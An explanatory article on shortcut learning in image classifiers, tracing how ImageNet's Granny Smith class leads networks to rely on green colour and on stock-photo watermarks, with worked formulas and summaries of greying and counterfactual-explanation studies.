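# Colour artifacts learned as shortcuts by image classifiers: the green Granny Smith apple in ImageNet

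## Classifiers, colour pictures and shortcuts

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which have millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes these numbers on labelled example pictures until the outputs match the labels. The program is given no description of a goldfish, so it learns to use whatever separates the classes in the examples. Sometimes that is a simple property that the pictures of one class happen to share, such as a colour. The classifier then does well on pictures that have the property and badly on pictures that lack it. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

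The Granny Smith, a green apple, is one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to train and compare classifiers. In one documented case, a classifier recognised Granny Smiths in colour but stopped doing so as an experimenter turned the photographs grey. How to interpret this result depends a good deal on which other classes ImageNet includes and on exactly what greying removes from a picture.

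### What the network outputs

For each picture the network computes one score per class. The course notebook *Image classification using deep learning* lists a typical network layer by layer: about 138 million adjustable numbers, ending in a layer of 1,000 outputs. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores z₁ to z₁₀₀₀ into positive shares that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

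The network predicts the class with the largest share. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, note that many researchers read this share as the network's confidence. That reading is loose, because the formula doesn't guarantee that predictions with a share of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Top-1 accuracy is the fraction of test pictures for which the predicted class matches the label, and top-5 accuracy is the fraction for which the label is among the five classes with the largest shares.

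Because the shares always add up to 1, the classifier has no "none of these" option. A photograph of something that is not on the list still gets a class, and any share that one class loses goes to the other 999.

### ImageNet and its one apple

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full ImageNet held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories by August 2014. The categories come from WordNet, a database of English that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, with "whippet" below "dog". People usually use "ImageNet" to mean ImageNet-1k, a subset that the organisers of a yearly competition fixed in 2012. It has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training pictures, with between 732 and 1,300 in each class. *Multi-path Convolutional Neural Networks for Complex Image Classification* (2015) reports that most classes have 1,300.

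There are also 50 validation pictures and 100 test pictures per class. The organisers don't release the test labels, so researchers generally measure accuracy on the validation pictures. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes this practice, and papers still follow it. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), for example, uses the validation set as its test set for the same reason. With only 50 validation pictures per class, one more or one fewer correct Granny Smith changes the accuracy for that class by two percentage points. Getting all 50 wrong instead of right would lower accuracy on ImageNet as a whole by only a tenth of a point, which is too little to notice in the overall figure.

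For each class, ImageNet's organisers queried several image search engines with the WordNet names, added words from the parent categories, and repeated the queries in languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then voted on whether each candidate showed the object. The labels are good, since Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test pictures by hand and found five errors. But correct labels don't make the pictures more varied, and a web search for Granny Smith in any language returns mostly pictures of green apples.

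Granny Smith is the only apple among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In the *Dataset Card for ImageNet* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets, the classes are numbered from 0 and Granny Smith is number 948. It comes after mushroom and before strawberry, orange, lemon, fig, pineapple, banana, jackfruit, custard apple and pomegranate. Pineapple and custard apple are different fruits, and the list has no Red Delicious, Golden Delicious or plain "apple". The organisers' own list, ImageNet's *1000 synsets for Task 2 (same as in ILSVRC2012)*, also has no other apple.

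The list has no general "apple" class because no class on it may be an ancestor of another in WordNet, and "apple" is an ancestor of "Granny Smith". The rule would still have allowed other apple varieties, just as it allowed 120 dog breeds.

Granny Smith is the only apple class in ImageNet, and this bears on nearly every finding about the class. Training never requires the network to tell a Granny Smith from a red apple, so "recognise apples" and "recognise green apples" would score about equally well in training, even though the first rule gets the variety wrong for red apples. Having only one apple class also affects what counts as a mistake. A person shown a grey photograph of an apple cannot name the variety and might fairly refuse to, but the variety hardly matters when choosing from ImageNet's list. A classifier that moves a greyed Granny Smith to another class has moved it to something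 that is not an apple. Answers for a red apple are harder to judge. It has no correct class on the list, so "pomegranate" is not plainly a worse answer than "Granny Smith", though most people would find it odder.

### What greying removes

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels, each with three values for red, green and blue. *Color Space Conversions*, from the documentation of the image library Mahotas, describes this grid as an array of height by width by three. Each value usually has eight bits, which gives 256 levels from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum).

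To make a greyscale version, software replaces the three values with one weighted sum:

grey = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

The weights come from television engineering and appear in the ITU standard *Studio encoding parameters of digital television* (2011). Green has the largest weight because human eyes are most sensitive to it. The widely used library OpenCV applies the same formula, according to its *Color conversions* page. Singh and colleagues also use it in their colour experiments, with the first weight cut to 0.29. They then copy the grey value into all three channels, so a network built for colour pictures needs no changes to take the grey one.

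Here is the formula on three pixels, the first two of which could come from the skins of two different apples in good light:

| Pixel | R, G, B | Weighted sum | Grey value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple green | 110, 160, 60 | 32.89 + 93.92 + 6.84 = 133.65 | 134 |
| Pale red | 220, 100, 80 | 65.78 + 58.70 + 9.12 = 133.60 | 134 |
| Deep red | 150, 20, 30 | 44.85 + 11.74 + 3.42 = 60.01 | 60 |

After greying, the apple green and pale red pixels are both (134, 134, 134), so no classifier could tell from that pixel alone which colour it had been. The deep red comes out much darker, though, so some differences between colours survive as differences in brightness. Greying removes hue (red against green) and saturation (vivid against dull). The apple's outline, stem, speckles and skin highlight remain, as far as they differ from their surroundings in brightness.

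That makes greying a fairly clean intervention. If a classifier recognises an apple in colour but fails on the grey copy, it relied on colour, though not necessarily on colour alone.

### Shortcuts and the words around them

The usual reference for the general phenomenon is Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, and they open with animals. Rats in a maze seemed to find their way by subtle differences in the colour of the walls, which was surprising, since a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. It turned out that the rats were smelling the paint. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the remarkable colour vision was gone. (The story rests on a personal communication from the early 1990s, which its source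 confirmed by email in 2019. It is an illustration and should carry no more weight than that.)

The rats had solved the task without using the ability that the experimenters wanted to measure, and the score alone could not show this.

Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about networks with a toy problem, in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions.

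"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" sorts decision rules into four nested sets. The largest contains every possible rule, most of them useless. The second contains the rules that get the training pictures right, including those that have merely memorised them. The third contains the rules that also get new pictures of the same kind right. The innermost contains the intended solution, which keeps working when conditions change. A shortcut belongs to the third set but not the innermost, so it works on new pictures of the same kind but can fail when conditions change. Overfitting is a different failure, in which a network does well on its training pictures but poorly even on new ones from the same source.

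The innermost set holds the intended solution, which Geirhos and colleagues concede is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", since nothing in the training pictures identifies it. People who look at stars and moons expect shape to matter and position not to, but the network was given no such instruction. The network's design also affects which rule it learns. A convolutional network, the kind that dominated image work for years, applies the same pattern detectors at every position, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this would have kept it from taking the position shortcut. A standard convolutional network has no comparable constraint to keep it from using colour.

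An *artifact* is a regularity in a dataset that comes from how people made or collected the pictures, not from what the class is. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token that the hospital places on its scans. The token, which has nothing to do with lungs, is an artifact.

The terms *core* and *spurious* describe how a feature relates to the object, regardless of where the regularity came from. *Salient ImageNet* (2021), which mapped such features across ImageNet pictures, defines core features as those that are always part of the object's definition, and spurious features as those that tend to occur with the object without being part of it. Its example of a spurious feature is fingers in pictures of the class "Band Aid". Grass behind a cow is also spurious in this sense, but it is hardly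 an artifact, since cows do stand on grass in the real world.

The term *shortcut* refers to the rule a network learns, not the feature the rule uses. Data can contain a spurious feature that no network relies on, and a network can rely so heavily on a genuine feature that its rule fails when that feature is missing. Geirhos and colleagues treat recognising objects by texture while ignoring shape as shortcut learning, even though texture is a real property of the object. Green skin is also a real property of a Granny Smith, which is why people dispute whether its colour should count as an artifact.

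### Why test accuracy does not reveal a shortcut

Researchers usually train a classifier on one set of pictures and test it on a separate set. This detects memorising but not shortcuts, because the test pictures come from the same source and have the same regularities. In ImageNet this similarity is deliberate. Russakovsky and colleagues took the training pictures from the existing collection, gathered more by the same strategy, and divided the new ones at random into validation and test sets.

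Suppose that 49 of the 50 Granny Smiths in the ImageNet validation set are green and one is not. A classifier that recognises the apple in any colour and an otherwise equally good one that recognises it only when it is green can then differ on only one picture. That picture changes accuracy by two percentage points on the class and by 0.002 points on ImageNet as a whole, which is too little to notice.

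Ordinary testing assumes that the pictures a model is later used on will follow the same distribution as the test pictures. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and even small shifts lower accuracy. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new test pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could and again using pictures from the photo site Flickr from a similar period. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models, and the best model fell from 83% to 72%. The ranking of the models barely changed, which is evidence against the idea that researchers had simply tuned their models to the old test pictures. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images.

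A test of this kind would probably not reveal a colour shortcut, because new Flickr photographs of Granny Smiths still show green apples. To find out whether a classifier depends on the green, researchers have to deliberately break the link between the class and the colour.

Geirhos and colleagues set conditions for a good test of that sort, including a clear shift away from the training data and a well-defined right answer. Turning a picture of an apple grey easily meets the first condition, since the change to each pixel is known. It meets the second less clearly. "Granny Smith" is still the best available label for the grey picture because it is the only apple on the list, but a person who wanted to confirm the variety could not do so without the colour.

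## Turning Granny Smith apples grey until the classifier fails

The documented case comes from *Meaningfully Explaining Model Mistakes Using Conceptual Counterfactuals* (2021), in which Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou of Stanford University present a method that explains a classifier's mistakes in everyday terms such as "snow" or "greenness". To check the method, they needed mistakes whose cause they already knew, so they took a picture of a green apple that a classifier recognised and degraded its colour until recognition failed. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, published the work in 2022 as *Meaningfully debugging model mistakes using conceptual counterfactual explanations*.

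The paper therefore treats the colour shortcut as a premise, in one short section and an appendix. It presents much evidence about the explanation method but little about the apples.

### The greying test

Abid and colleagues used a SqueezeNet classifier already trained on ImageNet. SqueezeNet is a small network designed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, with a fiftieth as many parameters.

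They started from one test photograph of a Granny Smith that SqueezeNet classified correctly, and blended it step by step with its own greyscale version. If s is the share of grey in the blend, each of a pixel's three values becomes

blended value = (1 − s) × colour value + s × grey value

An apple-green pixel (110, 160, 60) has a grey value of 134. At s = 0.5 it becomes (122, 147, 97), a duller green. At s = 0.9 it becomes (132, 137, 127), which most people would call grey. The grey value stays at 134 throughout, and only the vividness falls.

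At each step, Abid and colleagues recorded the probability SqueezeNet gave to "Granny Smith". They also computed a greenness score, which measures how much adding greenness would help correct the prediction. As the picture lost its colour, the probability fell and the greenness score rose. Eventually SqueezeNet classified the apple as a mortar, the bowl used for grinding spices.

A mortar is a less strange answer than it sounds, because the classifier has no other apple class to choose and mortars are round, smooth and often made of grey stone. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) reports a similar pattern for a different network, GoogLeNet, which mostly confused greyed food with objects such as tableware, cookware, containers, fungi and fish.

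Abid and colleagues then repeated the test on 25 photographs of Granny Smiths. The same trends generally held, with a few exceptions, and the average greenness score still rose. The paper mainly summarises the 25 runs with that average and does not report how many of the apples SqueezeNet had stopped classifying as Granny Smiths by the time they were fully grey.

They also tried two pictures in which red is the distinguishing colour, one of a strawberry and one of a robin (ImageNet's robin is the American one, with a brick-red breast). When they removed the red until the classifier failed, the method ranked redness as the most important concept for correcting the mistake. Two pictures are very little evidence about strawberries and robins in general, but they make it less likely that the method returns "greenness" for any faded photograph.

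### How the greenness score works

The score comes from conceptual counterfactual explanation (CCE). A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, and CCE searches for claims such as "with more green in this picture, the classifier would have got it right". It tests them by editing the network's internal representation of the picture rather than the picture itself.

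To do this, Abid and colleagues split the network in two just before its last layer. The lower part, b, turns a picture x into a list of numbers b(x), called an embedding. The upper part turns the embedding into class scores. CCE changes only the embedding.

The method first represents greenness as a direction in the embedding space. Abid and colleagues collected 100 pictures that show the concept and 100 that don't, and ran all 200 through the lower part of the network to get their embeddings. They then fitted a linear separator, a flat boundary that separates the green pictures from the others as well as possible. The concept vector c is perpendicular to this boundary and has length 1. Moving an embedding along c makes it more like the embeddings of green pictures. Kim and colleagues introduced such vectors in 2018 to measure how sensitive a network's predictions are to a concept.

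The signed distance of a picture from the boundary is its margin:

d = c · b(x) + φ

Here φ is a constant obtained from the fit. The separator classifies greenness as present in the picture when the margin is positive and absent when it is negative.

Abid and colleagues did this for 170 concepts, many of them from BRODEN, an existing collection of pictures with labelled visual concepts. The concepts include objects (mirrors), settings (streets), textures (stripes) and image qualities (blurriness). They tested each separator on pictures they had held back and dropped any separator that scored below 70%. This removed "mouse" (68%) and "awning" (66%), leaving a bank of 168. Greenness scored 90% and redness 96%, where guessing would give about 50%. These figures are for ResNet18, the network used in most of their experiments. SqueezeNet needed its own bank because a direction in one network has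 no meaning in another.

To explain a mistake, CCE adds a weighted mixture of the 168 concept vectors to the embedding and looks for the weights that correct the prediction most cheaply. It measures each concept in units of the largest margin, d_max, among the pictures used to learn it. A weight of 1 on redness thus adds the largest amount of redness that any of those pictures showed. The search minimises

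−log p + 0.1 × (|w₁| + … + |w₁₆₈|) + 0.01 × √(w₁² + … + w₁₆₈²)

where p is the share that the correct class receives after the change. The first term is about 3.0 when the share is 5% and about 0.1 when it is 90%, so minimising it pushes the prediction towards the right label. The second term charges 0.1 for each unit of weight on any concept. A concept that lowers the first term by less than this stays at exactly zero, which keeps the explanations short. The third term is a much weaker charge on the overall size of the weights.

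With only these terms, the search could add greenness to a picture that is already green, or add more redness than any photograph contains. CCE therefore limits each weight. In the slides for their conference talk, Abid and colleagues put the idea in two lines: you cannot remove a concept that isn't there, and you cannot add one that already is. The upper limit on a weight is 0 if the picture's margin d for that concept is above zero. Otherwise it is

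(d_max − d) / d_max

Suppose the maximum margin for greenness is 4 and a grey apple has a margin of −1. The limit is then (4 + 1) / 4 = 1.25. Each unit of weight adds 4 to the margin, so a weight of 1.25 adds 5 and raises the margin from −1 to 4, the greenest level in the examples. For an apple with a margin of +1, the limit would be 0.

The lower limit follows the same reasoning in reverse. It is 0 when the concept is absent, and otherwise it stops the margin from falling below the smallest value in the examples. (The formula in the paper divides by that smallest margin. Since it is normally negative, the lower limit would come out positive, and removing a concept would be impossible. Dividing by d_max, as in the upper limit, gives the behaviour that the text describes, so this is probably a misprint.)

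The search uses gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting all the weights in the direction that lowers the total. After each adjustment, it moves any weight outside its limits back to the nearest allowed value. The final weights are the scores. One picture takes less than 0.3 seconds on a single processor. In the slides' opening example, a classifier gives a photograph of a zebra a 78% share for "African crocodile", and CCE returns +0.43 for "field" and −0.79 for "water", meaning that more field or less water would have helped correct the mistake.

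The limits also affect how to read the apple curves. While the apple is plainly green, its margin for greenness is positive, and the rule keeps the greenness score at or below zero whatever the classifier relies on. Once the picture is grey enough for the margin to drop below zero, the upper limit jumps from 0 to about 1. Every score also starts near zero because a correct and confident prediction needs no correction. Some of the contrast between the two ends of the curve is therefore built into the method. But the higher limit allows the search to add greenness without requiring it, and each unit added carries a penalty of 0.1, so the score rises only if adding greenness moves SqueezeNet's prediction back towards "Granny Smith".

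### Tests with planted shortcuts

Abid and colleagues knew how they had changed the apple picture, but they could only infer what rule SqueezeNet had learned. In their main validation, they removed this uncertainty by deliberately training classifiers to learn a known shortcut. They built classifiers for five animals (cat, dog, bear, bird and elephant) by retraining the last layer of ResNet18 on 750 pictures. In each classifier's training pictures, one animal always appeared with one other thing. In one scenario, every dog was in snow.

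They made 20 such scenarios and confirmed that the classifiers did worse without the planted cue. They then took 50 pictures per scenario that showed the animal without the cue and that the classifier got wrong, and counted how often CCE put the missing cue among its top three concepts. As a control, they ran the same pictures through a network trained on a random mix of settings. Six of the 20 scenarios give an idea of the range:

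| Animal and planted cue | Accuracy with the cue | Accuracy without it | Cue in CCE's top three | Cue in top three, control network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, snow | 76% | 12% | 100% | 0% |
| Dog, horse | 70% | 36% | 100% | 50% |
| Dog, chair | 74% | 54% | 98% | 0% |
| Dog, grass | 96% | 56% | 70% | 0% |
| Bird, water | 78% | 42% | 96% | 66% |
| Elephant, building | 82% | 72% | 100% | 0% |

Averaged over all 20 scenarios, CCE ranked the true cue among its top three concepts for 95% of the mistakes, compared with 2% for three concepts chosen at random. CoCoX, an earlier concept-based method, reached 73%, but Abid and colleagues had to write their own version of it because its public code did not include the algorithm and its paper did not give the settings. Their version used a different solver and dropped CoCoX's separate concept list for each class, so the original might have done better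 or worse.

A simpler form of CCE that tries one concept at a time reached 91%, but it did badly in a few scenarios. With the dogs and chairs, for example, it found the cue in only 36% of mistakes. It also lacks the validity limits. Abid and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network trained on 50 images of dogs in water and 50 of dogs on beds. When the network misclassified a dog that was already in water, the simpler form still proposed adding water, whereas full CCE lowered the score for water.

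The control network is the part of this experiment most relevant to the apples. Its average is low, 4% in the paper's summary (the 20 separate figures average nearer 7%), but two of the figures are much higher. For birds, CCE put water in the top three for 66% of the pictures, even though nobody had planted a link between birds and water in that network. For dogs and horses the figure was 50%. The control was also a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, so it may have learned such links there. Or "water" may simply be a direction that helps turn a prediction into "bird". Either way, a high score for a concept does not establish that training planted a shortcut. The apple test's greenness scores cannot be compared with a control because the test has no control network.

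Real datasets seldom contain perfect correlations, and Abid and colleagues also varied the share of training pictures that contained the cue. CCE found the cue in most scenarios once that share reached about 20%. This is encouraging for a class such as Granny Smith, where a few of the training pictures may well show something other than a green apple.

To test CCE on a harder case, where the cue isn't in the concept bank, Abid and colleagues deleted the true concept from the bank in each scenario and looked at what CCE proposed instead. For dogs on beds, the top five concepts were sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle and headboard, from which a person could guess "bed". For dogs in snow, they were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight. They describe the substitutes as hints in almost all scenarios, which seems overstated for dogs in snow.

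The same problem could affect the apple. The bank contains greenness, redness, blueness and blackness, but no concept for whether a picture is in colour, so CCE cannot return "this photograph is grey". If the lack of colour were the real reason for the failure, greenness would be a natural substitute, because green is the colour that this picture has lost. Some newer methods need no list of concepts. Others, such as CounTEX, derive their concepts from text, but *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports that CounTEX produced identical or very similar explanations for a large portion of the pictures in its tests.

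The validation is good evidence that CCE can find a cue that a network depends on if the bank contains that cue. Abid and colleagues also applied CCE to skin and chest X-ray classifiers. The validation is indirect evidence about apples, because all 20 scenarios involve animals and objects or backgrounds, and none uses a colour as the planted cue.

### How good the evidence about the apples is

Greying is an intervention on the picture, so the curves are stronger evidence than a correlation would be. Colour mattered to SqueezeNet's prediction for the pictures that followed the trend, but it is much less clear how far this applies to the class as a whole or to other networks.

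The paper's most obvious gap is that it gives no accuracy for the class, in colour or in grey. Classifying the 50 validation pictures of the class once in colour and once in grey would have given both figures. Even a full count of failures among the 25 pictures would have been only a rough guide. If SqueezeNet had failed on 20 of them, the usual 95% confidence interval for the failure rate across the class would run from about 61% to 91%.

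Abid and colleagues explain the failure by saying that ImageNet's Granny Smiths "were always colored". They do not report checking this, though a person could look through the training pictures of one class in an afternoon. Doing so might also have revealed a second shortcut in the class, a stock-photo watermark. Even if they are right, the explanation doesn't work as it stands, because nearly all photographs in ImageNet are in colour, including those of zebras and minivans. If a lack of grey training pictures were enough to make a classifier fail on grey test pictures, it should fail on grey pictures of almost everything.

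Granny Smiths are nearly always the same colour. Minivans come in many colours, so a network that relied on any one of them would do badly in training. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* supports this explanation. The classes unaffected by greying had training pictures with strongly varying colours. Greying usually had little effect on manufactured objects, and the exceptions were objects with a typical colour, such as tennis balls and lifeboats. The failure on grey Granny Smiths is therefore better explained by the apples being nearly always green than by their pictures always being in colour, although nobody has counted the green apples.

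The choice of network also matters. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) compares 88 networks on ImageNet pictures in colour, in grey, and in grey with the contrast cut to 20%. Twelve of them, including both versions of SqueezeNet, scored below 50% on the low-contrast grey pictures. For the other 76, accuracy changed very little across the three conditions. SqueezeNet did worse partly because it starts from a lower accuracy. It was designed to match AlexNet, which gets only about 57% of ordinary colour pictures right, so a network at that level can fall below 50% with a fairly small loss.

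Mertens and colleagues found a similar spread when they shifted the hues of ImageNet pictures instead of removing them. Averaged over all shifts, the relative loss in performance was 41.5% for AlexNet, 22.9% for VGG16, 21.4% for ResNet18, 14.3% for DenseNet161 and 11.3% for ResNet50. More recent models also seem less affected by greying. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) examines networks that turn pictures into embeddings for other systems to use. Greying the pictures made the object's class harder to read from these embeddings, but the class remained clearly readable.

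The larger networks may still depend on green in this one class, which is too small to noticeably affect their overall accuracy. Even so, a result from SqueezeNet is a poor basis for a claim about image classifiers in general.

### Separating the loss of green from the greying

Greying the photograph removes colour from the leaves, the table and the fruit bowl as well as the apple, and produces a kind of image that was rare in the training data. SqueezeNet might have failed for any of these reasons, and blending the photograph with its greyscale version introduces them all at once. Several further tests could separate them, and other researchers have run most of these tests on other classes or networks.

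If grey pictures were a problem simply because they are unfamiliar, all classes should suffer. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* tested this four years before the apple experiment, by greying the whole ImageNet validation set and classifying it again with GoogLeNet. The losses were extremely uneven:

| Group or class | Change after greying |
|---|---|
| Lifeboats | −84% |
| Dishes | −67% |
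| Fruits | −60% |
| Tennis balls | −58% |
| Jack-o'-lanterns | −48% |
| Vegetables | −43% |
| Lipsticks | −42% |
| Wheeled vehicles | −3% |
| Measuring instruments | −1% |
| Seats | 0% |
| Electronic equipment | 0% |

So greying alone does not make the classifier fail, and unfamiliarity cannot be the main cause of the losses. The figures for whole groups count a confusion within the group, such as a lemon classified as an orange, as correct, so the classifier must have labelled much of the grey fruit as something other than fruit. The same study found that, at one intermediate layer of GoogLeNet, the most relevant detector for strawberries responded to red objects, ahead of detectors for dotted texture and triangular shape. Neither grey nor unripe strawberries activated it, so GoogLeNet often misclassified both.

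This is better evidence than the apple test that recognising fruit depends on colour, because it covers the full validation set. It also makes the Granny Smith seem less unusual. The study doesn't give a separate figure for the class, but mistaking a grey apple for a mortar is about what one would expect from a classifier shown fruit in grey.

Another control changes a picture's colours but keeps it colourful. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) rotated the three colour channels of ImageNet's validation pictures, so that, for instance, the green values became the red ones. Their two rotations turn the apple-green pixel (110, 160, 60) into a dark pink (160, 60, 110) or a blue (60, 110, 160). They then counted how many of the pictures that VGG16 had classified correctly kept their label. All 47 zebra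 pictures did under both rotations. Minivans kept their label 83% of the time and school buses 8%. In 80 classes, at least three quarters of the pictures lost their label.

Granny Smith is not among the 19 most affected classes that Wagner and colleagues list. The list runs from orange, with 1.4% of its pictures keeping their label, to a class with 7.3%, so VGG16 kept the label for at least 7.3% of Granny Smith pictures. The reason is unclear. VGG16 may depend less on colour for this class than SqueezeNet does, but a dark pink apple is also still rather like an apple, and the network has only one apple class. The rotation is also a less clean test than greying because it changes brightness, lowering the grey value of the example pixel from 134 to 96 or 101.

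Both of these controls still change the whole photograph. A more direct test would alter only the apple, then only the background. If SqueezeNet relies on green skin, greying the apple should lower its accuracy nearly as much as greying the full picture, and greying the background should lower it only a little. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) describes a small experiment of the first kind on trees. Its example pictures showed maples mostly in autumn colours and oaks mostly in green. Recolouring autumn maples green by hand in an image editor switched two of ResNet-50's predictions from maple to oak. When five oaks were given autumn colours, two were classified as maples, and the other three were still classified as oaks but with a higher share for maple. Ten pictures are a tiny sample, but the same method would work on apples, which could also be recoloured red or yellow.

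Researchers can also put colour back. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) presents a network that adds plausible colours to greyscale photographs, and compares how well VGG recognises each ImageNet class before and after. Many of the classes that gained most have a colour, or something close to one, in their name, such as green snake, orange and goldfinch. If a classifier that failed on a grey Granny Smith recognised it again once it was artificially coloured green, that would be more direct evidence that the missing green caused the failure than the failure alone.

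The apple test most lacks a network for comparison. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property* (Penzel, 2026) gradually changes a single property of a picture, much as Abid and colleagues did, but plots the responses of three networks side by side. One was trained on pictures of dark-furred cats and light-furred dogs, one on the opposite pairing, and one on unbiased data. The equivalent for the apple would be a second SqueezeNet whose training pictures included Granny Smiths in grey or in altered colours. Comparing the two curves would show how much of the loss comes from the apples always being green in the training pictures and how much would happen anyway.

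No later replication of the apple test appears to exist, although the code repository for *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes Using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) includes a notebook for the greying results. The nearest later work greys all of ImageNet for other purposes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) computes the effect of greying on each of the 1,000 classes, including Granny Smith, and plots the results as a distribution over classes. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) ranks the classes by how sensitive three networks are to greying, and only the tree frog is in the top five for all three. Tree frog pictures are also mostly green. The study takes the green tones as a sign that the networks do not rely on colour for frogs, which is hard to reconcile with the ranking.

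## A stock-photo watermark in the same class

Abid and colleagues chose their cue in advance and then removed it. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found a second shortcut in the Granny Smith class without having suspected one. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, they were developing a method that explains a classifier's decisions by altering images. When they altered images so that a network would classify them as Granny Smiths, marks that looked like lettering kept appearing.

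### Altering a picture until its class changes

A visual counterfactual is a picture changed as little as possible so that the classifier assigns it to a chosen class. Unlike CCE, generating visual counterfactuals involves editing the picture itself and needs no list of concepts, so it can reveal a cue nobody had thought of.

Boreiko and colleagues start from a picture x₀ and a target class k, and look for the picture x that solves

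maximise log p_k(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ ε and every value of x between 0 and 1

Here p_k(x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target class, d is a distance between images, and ε is the largest change allowed. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255. The search looks for the highest target-class probability within this limit, not the smallest change that flips the class. A person can compare the results for several values of ε side by side.

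A high share alone does not make the result useful. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) also requires a counterfactual to look like a real picture, stay close to the original and differ from it in few features.

The first of these is hard to achieve because the same formula also describes an attack. With an ordinary network, the search usually finds a noise-like pattern that a person can hardly see but that pushes the share for the target class close to 100%. Researchers call the resulting picture an adversarial example. It meets the formula's conditions but doesn't show a viewer what the network uses to recognise the class.

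Boreiko and colleagues therefore used a ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained to resist such attacks. Adversarial training alters each picture slightly to cause a mistake, then adjusts the network to give the right label anyway. Faint noise no longer fools the finished network. To raise the probability the network assigns to "cheetah", the search has to add features that resemble the cheetahs in the training pictures, such as spots.

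Under attack at one fixed distance, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified 0.0% of pictures correctly and the robust one 40.1%. But the robust network is less accurate on ordinary pictures, at 57.5% against 76.0%. Its counterfactuals explain a classifier that few people would choose to use, so anything they reveal needs checking on other networks.

### Why the distance matters

The other choice is how to measure the distance d. If δ₁ to δₙ are the changes to the n pixel values, the lₚ distance is

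d = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

The exponent p determines whether it is cheaper to make a few big changes or many small ones. Compare a change of 0.4 to a single value with a change of 0.1 to each of four values. The total change is the same, but the sum inside the brackets is not:

| Distance | One value changed by 0.4 | Four values changed by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| l1.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
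| l2 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

With l1, spreading a change over more values doesn't reduce the sum, so the search pushes the few values that have the most effect to extremes, which leaves specks of unnatural colour. With l2, spreading a change over four values cuts the sum to a quarter, so the search alters the whole picture slightly, including the background. With l1.5, the same spreading halves the sum. Boreiko and colleagues chose l1.5 as a compromise, and in their examples most of the changes fall on the object.

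They also asked 18 machine-learning researchers to judge counterfactuals made from 94 pictures. The judges found 38% of the l1.5 pictures realistic, compared with 34% for l2 and 24% for l1. They rated 49% of the l1.5 pictures subtle yet understandable, compared with 42% for l2 and 35% for l1. The judges also found that 63% of the l1.5 pictures and 64% of the l2 pictures showed meaningful features of the target class.

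For finding shortcuts, it probably matters more that the changes are easy to interpret. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the ideal counterfactual as one that modifies a single concept. Lettering on an otherwise familiar vegetable comes close.

### Lettering on a bell pepper

The original photograph showed a bell pepper, and the robust network assigned that class a probability of 95%. After the search altered the photograph, the network assigned "Granny Smith" a probability of 94%, and text-like marks had appeared in the picture. Boreiko and colleagues saw such marks consistently when Granny Smith was the target. The marks also appeared with the l2 distance, so they are not specific to l1.5. The l1 pictures showed mainly colour specks.

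Hardly any of the class's training pictures contain text in the ordinary sense, so Boreiko and colleagues guessed that the lettering came from watermarks. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of pictures collected from the web, describes a watermark as a visible marker, often semi-transparent text or a logo, embedded in a picture to assert ownership or deter unauthorised use. Stock-photo agencies put watermarks on their online previews, and the web searches used to build ImageNet could easily have picked up those previews.

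The guess was easy to check by looking at the training pictures. Of the 1,300 pictures of Granny Smiths, 90 (6.9%) carried a watermark, and 53 (4.1%) carried the watermark of one agency, iStockphoto. Other ImageNet classes also contain watermarked pictures. Boreiko and colleagues write that such a concentration of one watermark "seems to only be present" in this class, but they give no counts for the others.

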